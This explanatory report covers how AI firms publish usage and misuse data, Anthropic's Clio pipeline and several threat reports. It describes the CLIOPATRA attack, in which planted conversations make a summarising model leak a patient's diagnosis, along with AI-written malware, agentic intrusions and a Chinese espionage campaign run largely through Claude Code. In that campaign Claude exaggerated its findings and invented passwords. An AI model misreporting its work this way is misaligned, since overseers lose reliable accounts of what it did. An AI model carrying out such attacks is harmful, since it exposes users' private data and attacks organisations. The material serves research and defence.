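# How AI companies voluntarily publish usage and misuse data, and whether this can replace regulator access

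## What do AI companies know about the use of their models, and how much do they publish?

Usage data consists of records of what people and businesses do with an AI model after its release, and the statistics drawn from them. The companies that run the models hold most of these records. OpenAI controls the systems that carry every message to ChatGPT and every reply, as Anthropic does for Claude and Google does for Gemini. Governments, researchers and the public see very little of this data.

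Some AI companies voluntarily publish part of what they know about how their models are used. Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on the work tasks people use Claude for. It produces them with Clio, a system that summarises large numbers of conversations without staff reading them. OpenAI and the Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking hackers, publish threat reports, which describe the malicious users they found on their own services and what they did about them. In each case the company chooses the subject, the figures and the date. A regulator with legal access could demand data, ask follow-up questions and check the answers. Whether voluntary publication can replace that power depends first on what the companies know and how much of it they publish.

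There is demand for such data because the tests that developers and government institutes run before a model's release cannot fully predict what follows, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. Harm depends on who uses a model, for what, and with which other tools attached. The paper calls for governments to lead post-deployment monitoring, which means tracking how people use a released model and with what effects.

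### Who holds the records

A model can reach its users by several paths, and the path settles who sees the conversation.

OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, runs it and supplies the app, so it holds the whole record of use. More than one company handles the data when another firm builds the model into its own product through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call on another's. Duolingo Max, a language-learning app, used OpenAI's GPT-4 in this way. Duolingo collects the usage data, but the learner's text also goes to the host that runs the model. The host can process that text, and often does so in anonymised form for safety monitoring or commercial purposes, but Duolingo and its learners expect a degree of privacy from it. The host may also know little about the setting, because a request to rank ten people looks much the same whether it comes from a recruiter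 or a football coach.

Sometimes a third company hosts the model. Microsoft has run Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, on its Azure cloud servers and offered application makers access through an API. Microsoft then receives the traffic, and what Mistral learns about it presumably depends on their agreement.

Use is hardest to track on the last path, where a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, for anyone to download. Many people who download a model run it on servers rented from a cloud company, so at least one large firm has records. But a business or private person with suitable hardware can run the model without a cloud company. Stein and colleagues judge that collecting data at scale from these many small hosts would be difficult. This limits both voluntary publication and regulator access, because the developer has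 no records of this use to publish or to give a regulator.

### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues divide post-deployment information into three kinds and list data points that governments could start to request. The table shows some of these data points, with the drawbacks they identify for each.

| Kind of information | Who usually has it | Data points to request | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
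| Integration and model usage | The host that runs the model | Number of users and volume of requests; usage by industry and by region; minutes of downtime | Industry and regional figures show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Application use | The firm that makes the app | Purpose of a request, such as CV screening or therapy; how far the app lets the model use tools such as a web browser; anonymised chat logs from users who consent | Privacy; users who know that they are sharing their logs may not be typical |
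| Impacts and incidents | Often outside observers; companies for misuse counts | Refused requests and closed accounts; reports of harmful events | A firm that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it; details may help attackers; nobody finds it easy to define an AI incident |

Integration information covers where models are used. The US Census Bureau collects some of it by surveying businesses about whether they use AI, so governments do not always have to rely on developers for it. Application use covers how models are used within a product. Logs might show, for example, that many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, so a bias in one system would affect the same applicant at several firms. Impacts and incidents are the effects of that use, such as a rejected applicant, stolen records or a shift in employment.

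The paper's title includes the word "interconnected" because each source of data shows only part of a model's impact. A count of CV-screening requests cannot establish that anyone suffered discrimination, and a single complaint doesn't show how many other people faced the same system. Combining the two makes it possible to start to estimate the harm and identify a remedy, but different parties hold the data. An AI company sees a conversation but rarely what the user did afterwards, so even if it published every statistic it had, much of the impact would remain unknown. Somebody would still have to join its figures to incident reports, labour statistics or surveys of the people affected, and Stein and colleagues think governments are best placed to do so.

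### Why companies hold data back

AI companies usually cite user privacy, business customers' expectation of confidentiality, and competition as reasons for not publishing more usage data. All three concerns are real, but each applies to different data, so no single one justifies withholding everything.

Privacy is a strong reason not to release conversations, because people put personal matters into their prompts and do not expect strangers to read them. It is a much weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures, such as the share of requests that concern medicine or the number of users in a country, provided that the groups are large enough to hide any individual. Similarly, customers that build products on an AI company's model do not want it to describe those products publicly, but the company can publish totals for a whole industry without exposing any one product.

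Companies' competitive reasons for secrecy are strongest for the industry and regional totals they could publish without compromising privacy, because rivals could use those totals to see which markets are growing and which nobody has served. Stein and colleagues observe that companies keep such information private by default, and add that limited publication might encourage useful competition. If so, some of the public's gain would come at the incumbent's expense, and no company can be expected to weigh the two impartially. Confidential disclosure to an authority would address the commercial concern, but Stein and colleagues also warn of conflicts between commercial interests and public safety where governments have promised full confidentiality.

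If a company publishes a detailed account of how it caught a hacker, other hackers may learn how to avoid detection. Publishing only the number of accounts closed for misuse can mislead readers, because a company that looks harder for abuse will close more accounts and may appear to have more abuse than other companies.

### Three routes out of the company

AI companies can publish information about how their models are used, share it privately with a government, or disclose it because a law requires it. Only publication by its nature serves everyone, including journalists and rival researchers. But companies decide what to include, and Stein and colleagues found that their incentives to share are limited.

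Companies can voluntarily give governments data that is too sensitive to publish. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest a similar stream for AI usage. They also propose expanding the agreements under which the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, since renamed, arranged to test models before release. Such arrangements are quick to set up and easy to adjust, but they depend on goodwill, and the companies that share the most information may not be the ones a government most needs to know about.

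Legal duties also apply to companies that would not share data voluntarily. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 empowers the statistics office to make businesses answer its surveys, and the EU's AI Act contains duties on post-market monitoring and serious incidents. The weakness of this approach is that the authority has to know enough to request the right information. Stein and colleagues therefore describe a cycle in which the authority requests a figure, analyses it and then asks a better question. Publication alone does not let the authority follow up in this way.

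Outsiders who can't get usage data by any of these routes have to find other sources. Some researchers use web-traffic estimates from the firm SimilarWeb, and others have built WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them.

### How much companies publish

The most systematic measure of company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a large general model on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose specific information. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

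Scores varied widely around that average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each; without IBM, the mean would be about 36. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba form a middle group that also averages 36. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, usage data and the models' resulting impact on the economy.

Several of the index's questions match what Stein and colleagues want governments to request. Five indicators cover usage data, including the amount of usage, a breakdown of queries by category, and statistics by country or region. Seven more cover impact, including the main business users and the largest government contracts. Another seven cover monitoring after deployment, such as whether the company discloses misuse incidents and whether it coordinates with governments. Some indicators apply only to the channels for which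 a developer has usage data, so a company that openly releases its weights does not lose those points for failing to report how the model is used on other people's machines.

The drop from 58 to about 40 only partly reflects a decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's public page, explains that the team added new indicators and raised the bar for several others, so a company that disclosed as much as before could score lower. The set of companies also changed, with xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored for the first time. In 2024 every company submitted a report about itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to assemble the information on six of the 13, including Anthropic and Mistral. Scores for usage data are hardly comparable across editions, because only two of the twelve indicators on usage and impact come from the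 earlier ones.

Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by 2, and a stricter questionnaire alone is unlikely to explain such different falls. The safest reading is that disclosure about use was low in late 2025, but the index does not show whether it was higher a year earlier. The newest edition on the project's page dates from December 2025, so its scores do not cover anything companies have published in 2026.

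The index offers some clues to why companies publish. Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rank in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these firms want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. Firms that sell mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than those that serve consumers, perhaps because corporate buyers ask more questions before signing a contract. Attention from researchers also leads companies to disclose more. When the researchers asked companies to write their own reports in 2024, the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Even so, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to increase disclosure on many of the most opaque topics.

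### The New Delhi commitments

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These are two voluntary pledges by AI developers, one on usage data and one on testing models in under-represented languages. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the advisory firm The Asia Group, names eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is among the eleven. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of signatories at thirteen.

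The signatories promised to develop richer measures of how AI spreads through the world economy and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. They may do so directly or through international collaborations, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*. The stated purpose is to provide evidence for policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic transformation, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Companies may also have a self-interested reason to publish, since supplying the figures gives them some influence over the debate.

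The pledge provides little data for oversight. It concerns economic use, so a company could keep it in full without publishing anything about fraud, hacking or harm to users. Reactions at the summit were mixed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and that he hoped binding international agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that child safety, national security and loss of control were widely discussed in the corridors but left out of the official outcome.

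It is hard to judge whether signatories are delivering on the pledge before the deadline at Geneva. Not every new report would be a result of the pledge, since Anthropic had already been publishing its Economic Index for a year when it signed. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the framework as an online interface where organisations report on their practices and policies, so it is better suited to announcing a statistical programme than to inspecting the statistics. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts the following month.

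## How are private conversations turned into published usage statistics?

The statistics that companies promised in New Delhi have to come from conversations that outsiders are not allowed to read. Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented system for producing such statistics. It reduces a large sample of conversations to a list of titled groups with a count for each (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

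### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Marta, who runs a bakery with eight employees in Girona, writes to Claude in Spanish. The program she uses to order flour counts every delivery twice, so she pastes in the code and asks for help.

Clio first extracts facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. Ordinary software counts the messages, while a small, cheap Claude model reads the text and answers set questions, such as which language the user writes in and what task she wants done. The model is instructed to answer in English, in at most two sentences, and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. Marta's conversation becomes something like "the task is to fix an error in an ordering program that counts deliveries twice". This summary, the first of four privacy layers, no longer mentions Marta, the bakery or Girona.

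A second model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places it close to sentences with a similar meaning. Clio then groups the embeddings using k-means, an algorithm that starts with k centre points, assigns each sentence to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic sets k according to the sample size, and k can be many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values secret because a spammer could use them to work out how much traffic would go undetected.

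Marta's sentence goes into a cluster with, say, 200 others about faulty stock and ordering programs. As the second privacy layer, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger Claude model then reads 50 sentences from the cluster, along with 50 of the nearest ones outside it, and writes a short title and a description that distinguish the cluster. The third layer is the model's instructions, which again forbid private information. For the fourth, Claude scores each description from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those below 3.

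Thousands of clusters are too many to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It sorts them into groups of about 40 similar clusters, then has Claude propose broader categories, merge duplicate categories and assign each cluster to one. Marta's cluster might go under "Debug business software", which might in turn go under "Develop and maintain software". An analyst sees the titles, descriptions and counts, but never Marta's messages.

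### How well it works

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics, in 15 languages and across 20 categories. Clio put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. The test was somewhat easier than real use, because Clio received the 20 categories in advance and only had to sort its clusters into them. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful topics such as drug manufacturing, where an overseer would most want reliable figures. Tamkin and colleagues attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which also made the test conversations worse.

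A privacy test on 5,000 real conversations used a Claude model as the judge. The model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no finished cluster description scored below 4 out of 5 for privacy.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the method costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or roughly $500 for a million, so computing costs are no reason for a large AI company not to publish statistics. The estimate doesn't include staff time for checking the results.

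All the results in the 2024 paper come from users of the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues left out Team and Enterprise accounts, all API customers, and organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from retaining their data. If Marta's bakery had used a stock-control product built on Claude, her request would not have been counted.

### What the minimum size hides

The privacy layers also remove information that the public might need. Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 and 20 people in a sample ask for help forging prescriptions. If their conversations form a separate cluster, Clio discards it. If k-means groups them with 300 ordinary questions about prescriptions, the cluster gets a harmless title. Either way, the published output doesn't mention forgery. Clio analyzes only a sample of conversations, so if the sample includes one in 40, there were probably about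 800 such requests in the full traffic. Clio would also discard a cluster of 200 such conversations from one person, because the minimum applies to accounts as well as conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. A published list of clusters is therefore good evidence of common uses, but if a dangerous use is missing from the list, that is very weak evidence that it doesn't occur.

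When Anthropic's own safety staff run Clio, they switch off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. They also run it on some API traffic. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results, and they review suspicious clusters by hand before they close any account. These employees would therefore be able to see the 20 forgers, and Anthropic could count them for a regulator without collecting any new data.

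### An attack on a copy of Clio

Clio's privacy layers come with no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues rely on the layers together to catch what any single layer misses. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested whether an outsider could defeat all the layers at once.

Researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own machine, not Anthropic's system. They mixed invented medical conversations, each by a fictional patient, into 1,000 public chats from the WildChat collection. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the diagnosis. The attacker planted conversations designed to fall into the same cluster as the patient's and to get the model that writes the cluster description to reveal the illness.

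The attack extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases against a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, and its answers were almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the attacker got an answer in only 17% of cases, though every answer was correct. The attack also succeeded less often in larger pools of chats. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the success rate fell from 26% in a pool of 1,000 chats to 2% in a pool of 100,000. Clio's last layer, an automated privacy check, flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions the attack had produced that disclosed a diagnosis.

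Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic before publication. They say the company replied promptly, questioned how feasible such an attack would be, accepted that the general risk exists, and listed remedies it was exploring, such as better filtering of sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. Anthropic explained its doubts in August 2026, in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*. It wrote that an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the company will draw its sample or what question a researcher will ask. The planted conversations would then have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic, cluster tightly, and pass both automated and human review. Anthropic considers this possible but far too much work for the reward.

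Annamalai and colleagues are not persuaded. They point out that outside researchers now help design some studies, so those researchers or their acquaintances could know what to target, and that Anthropic itself has described malicious users who send enormous numbers of messages. Anthropic seems right that the danger to any one user is small, but nobody can quantify it, and it may grow as the company involves more outsiders.

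Urania, a system from Google, does offer a numerical privacy guarantee. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the output much. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance for failure, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with ε set to 25, they answered correctly 48% of the time with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. An ε of 25 is a very weak guarantee, since e^25 is about 72 billion, and real deployments normally use much smaller values.

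Urania also has drawbacks. The noise makes the statistics noticeably worse, for instance by losing topics, and the guarantee covers one conversation rather than everything a person has written. Kairouz, one of the three who attacked Clio, works at Google Research, but the Urania paper openly reports these drawbacks.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Companies normally choose both the questions their published statistics address and the answers they publish. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 26 August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies: a language-technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers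 and gave the groups the resulting clusters and counts.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential business information and information that would help people misuse Claude. The partners were free to publish findings that Anthropic didn't welcome. The Stanford group reported that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves.

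Anthropic still controlled much of the process. It picked partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs and made the final decision on which data to share. It altered or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly those describing how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. The sample again contained no Team, Enterprise or API customers.

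Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description echoed the project's own wording. Anthropic does not consider this a breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, but still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. That will protect users better but hide more of the rare uses. The audit is good evidence that readers of the published clusters cannot easily identify users. It did not test the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, because the specialists worked from finished clusters and could not plant conversations beforehand.

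The pilot also showed how much the results depend on a question's wording. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one, however trivial. Clio's instructions also favour cluster titles that clearly describe harm, so a cluster's title may sound worse than most of the conversations in it. Anthropic therefore warns against using clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead. The 2024 accuracy figures apply only to conversation topics. Nobody had validated Claude's judgements of users' moods or of its own behaviour, which the Oxford study relies on. That study found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, but Claude rated both warmth and mood from the same text, which alone could produce some of the link.

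### The Economic Index

Anthropic's most regular publication, the Economic Index, sorts conversations using an existing list of work tasks. The list comes from O*NET, a database of the tasks in around 800 US occupations (Anthropic, 2026). Claude matches each conversation to a task, and each task belongs to an occupation. Marta's request would probably count as modifying software to correct errors, a task for programmers, and the Index would not show that she is a baker. It measures which kinds of work people bring to Claude but gives little information about who those people are.

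Claude also classifies how people work with it. Anthropic calls it automation when the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation when the user learns something, asks for feedback or improves a text with Claude.

Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, covered tasks and automation. Its September 2025 report added figures by country and for business customers' API traffic. That report classed 77% of API use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2025). The gap matters for the pilot and the 2024 paper because both left out the customers who automate most.

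The January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, introduced measures such as task difficulty and success. Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, up from 21% in January 2025. Correcting software errors accounted for 6%. Another report followed in March 2026, and the newest is from June.

For the June report, Anthropic (2026) combined usage data with a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic concedes that this may be because enthusiasts delegate more. The respondents were also far from typical workers, as about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employees in the United States. The report also found that the share of conversations that are personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at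 weekends.

Until June 2026, every report used seven-day samples taken months apart, which created at least one false impression. In January 2025, 41% of Claude.ai conversations were automated and 56% augmented. By August, automation had overtaken augmentation, which looked like a rapid shift towards handing work over to Claude. In November, automation was down to 45%, behind augmentation at 52%, and Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of the trend. Readers could not have known this from the September report alone. Anthropic now samples continuously, which should make such errors rarer.

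The success measure relies on Claude to judge its own work, a weakness that better sampling will not fix. Claude reads the transcript and judges whether it completed the task, but it has no information on whether Marta's next flour order was correct. Anthropic compared its new measures with outside benchmarks and considers them directionally accurate. In a related check in the pilot, METR found that Claude's estimates of task length correlate with the time developers needed. Neither check shows that a given success rate is correct.

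Anyone can download the data behind the Index from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and reuse it under an open licence. *aieconindex*, a free software package, fetches the usage tables, the task descriptions and the breakdowns by country. Researchers can use these to recalculate Anthropic's percentages, compare releases or join the figures to employment statistics. The exact clusters from the 2026 pilot are also public. Outsiders cannot open a conversation to check that Claude put it under the right task. The nearest substitute is to run Clio's published instructions on WildChat, whose conversations are public. However, WildChat conversations lean towards casual and creative use, and some of the pilot's questions that worked well on them failed on Claude's real traffic.

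### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

The Index describes only one company's users, and people use ChatGPT quite differently. *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere published in 2025 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work and only about 4% concerned programming. On Claude.ai, computing and mathematical tasks made up 34% of conversations in November 2025. One study counts messages and the other counts conversations, but that can hardly explain such a large gap, so neither company's figures can represent AI use in general.

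OpenAI's method also differs. According to Annamalai and colleagues, software first removes personal details, then five classifiers sort the chats under fixed labels, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Fixed labels work well for counting how common something is, and they give an attacker fewer opportunities than Clio's free-form descriptions do. But a use that nobody thought to list has no label of its own.

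Wired reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, one of the study's co-authors, had left OpenAI. In a parting message, he reportedly told colleagues that the economic research team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. People close to the matter told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI answered that the team does rigorous work and that the company had only widened its scope. The complaint was about which research gets released, so it doesn't cast doubt on the ChatGPT figures. Outsiders can't settle it by examining those figures, because they would need to know what else the team had studied.

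## What do the reports on malicious use show, and what do they leave out?

Threat reports, like OpenAI's economic research, show outsiders only what the company releases. But they cover malicious use, which usage statistics miss because hackers and propagandists are few and a system like Clio drops small clusters from its public output. Investigators start with a few suspicious accounts, read what the users asked for and reconstruct the operation.

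### How investigators build a case

A case can begin with an automated alert, a tip or something an investigator notices elsewhere online. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose website carried copied articles and an index of national sovereignty favorable to Russia. Published research by security firms can also help link an account to malicious activity. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. Anthropic's staff use Clio to find suspicious groups of conversations.

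Investigators then look for linked accounts, because a single request seldom shows whether a user is malicious. Hackers ask ChatGPT to translate text, fix code or build a website, as millions of other people do, so OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour. In one Korean-language group, many accounts were active in the same narrow time windows and each stuck to one technical task.

The next step is attribution, or working out who is behind the accounts. The Korean group's language, working hours and choice of subjects matched an earlier report by the security firm Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomats. This fits what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI wrote that it could not make the attribution independently. This caution makes OpenAI's firmer attributions in the same report easier to believe.

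OpenAI closes the accounts and often shares technical indicators with other companies. These are traces, such as email addresses, web domains and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. OpenAI also uses what it learns to improve its detection.

Finally, the company decides which cases to publish. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's February 2025 report, presents its case studies as highlighting the types of threats the company has disrupted. Choosing cases this way is sensible for teaching other defenders, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. Outsiders also know little about the earlier steps. In 2024, the security magazine Dark Reading asked OpenAI precisely what it does to stop malicious users, but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed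 Influence Ops*.

### OpenAI's reports since 2024

OpenAI published its first report on malicious use, about state-affiliated hackers, in February 2024, and says it was the first AI lab to publish such reports. In May it published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Influence operations are covert attempts to sway public opinion, and OpenAI concluded that its services had not significantly increased the operators' audiences.

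Later reports each collected several cases. The June 2025 report contained ten, including a job scam from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks. Most of the people behind them had added AI to their existing routines, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) added that threat actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for one operation.

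Since June 2026 OpenAI has also published shorter reports, each covering one or two operations. The June report covered two Chinese campaigns. In August OpenAI reported on scams run from Poipet, Cambodia, and then on the Burke Institute. In October it reported on a Russian operation and an Iranian one. Shorter reports can reach other defenders sooner, but they make it harder to compare periods.

### Operation "Dark Clark"

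The Russian case from October 2026 is a good test of how much a reader can learn from a threat report. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the case "Dark Clark" and covers the actor, the activity and the impact.

The group was in Russia, where OpenAI blocks access, so its members used VPNs to hide their location. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but they also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify.

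Those reports described the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The Russians appear to have controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) recounts that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was original research that these recruits did without AI.

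The operators also reported that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's education authority and told schools in Peru to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish website picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

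OpenAI rated the impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A 1 means the activity stays on one platform and reaches no wider audience. Ben Nimmo devised the scale before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI gave the "Dark Clark" operation a 5, its highest rating up to then, because a politician had responded in public.

Anyone can look up the Peruvian story, the Polish story and the politician's reaction, but the claim that a forged email caused the school event is much harder to check, because readers depend on the operators' own reports and OpenAI's judgement of them. The operators had a reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI found that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".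 If the school chose Bandera for its own reasons, the politician's reaction is not evidence of the operation's reach.

The case came to light partly because the operators used ChatGPT for their paperwork. "In this case it helped get them caught," Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR. A more careful team could run the same fake centre, write its own memos and never appear in OpenAI's records.

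Outside checks work best where an operation leaves public traces. The Iranian operators in the same report placed almost 100 articles under seven false names, and NBC News traced at least 21 of them to one outlet, Middle East Monitor. OpenAI examined 36 of the articles that the Burke Institute's website linked to experts and found that 34 were copies. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts on the institute's list. None of them had heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. These checks confirm that the institute was a sham, but only OpenAI holds the evidence that Russians were promoting it through ChatGPT. Even OpenAI could not work out how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

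### Google's changing findings

Google took a broader approach in January 2025 with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. Its analysts studied the use of Gemini by state-backed groups they already tracked. They found users from at least 20 countries, and Iranian groups used it the most. Gemini helped the groups work faster at tasks such as research, translation and fixing code, but Google did not see them develop novel capabilities. This method could not detect groups that Google didn't already know about.

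Less than a year after that reassuring result, in November 2025, Google (2025) reported that attackers had moved past productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, used a language model while running to write malicious code on demand or disguise their own. Google was not quite consistent about how far this had gone. The report's summary described a new operational phase, but its key findings called the technique "still nascent". Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were experimenting with deploying such malware.

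In February 2026 Google described another malware family, HONESTCUE, that used Gemini's API to generate code. It also noted that attackers were beginning to take an interest in AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described use on an industrial scale. One criminal had an exploit, which Google believed AI had helped to develop, for a previously unknown software flaw. This was the first such case Google had identified. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that the criminal had planned a mass attack, and that Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented it.

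The September edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covered agents that attackers were already using. In one case they broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass password-stealing campaign, all in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The title quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst. Google's newest edition, from 16 November, describes attackers deploying autonomous frameworks in which several agents share the work.

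The individual cases in Google's reports are serious evidence that attackers can now do things with AI that Google had not seen in January 2025. The series is much weaker evidence of how fast misuse is growing, because Google widened the reports' scope. The January 2025 study concerned Gemini. The May 2026 edition also drew on Google's other research and on the work of Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins at other organisations. The September and November editions also cover misuse of other companies' AI tools. Readers therefore can't tell from the series whether misuse of Gemini itself has risen or fallen. Google also sells protection against these attacks, and its short announcement of the November findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes a Google defence product in the same sentence as the threat.

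### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic has published threat reports since April 2025. The first described a commercial service that ran influence campaigns for clients, and the report helped OpenAI connect the operation to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

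In its best-known report, published in November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions. It also reported that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords. Including this detail made the story less dramatic, which counts in favour of the company's honesty.

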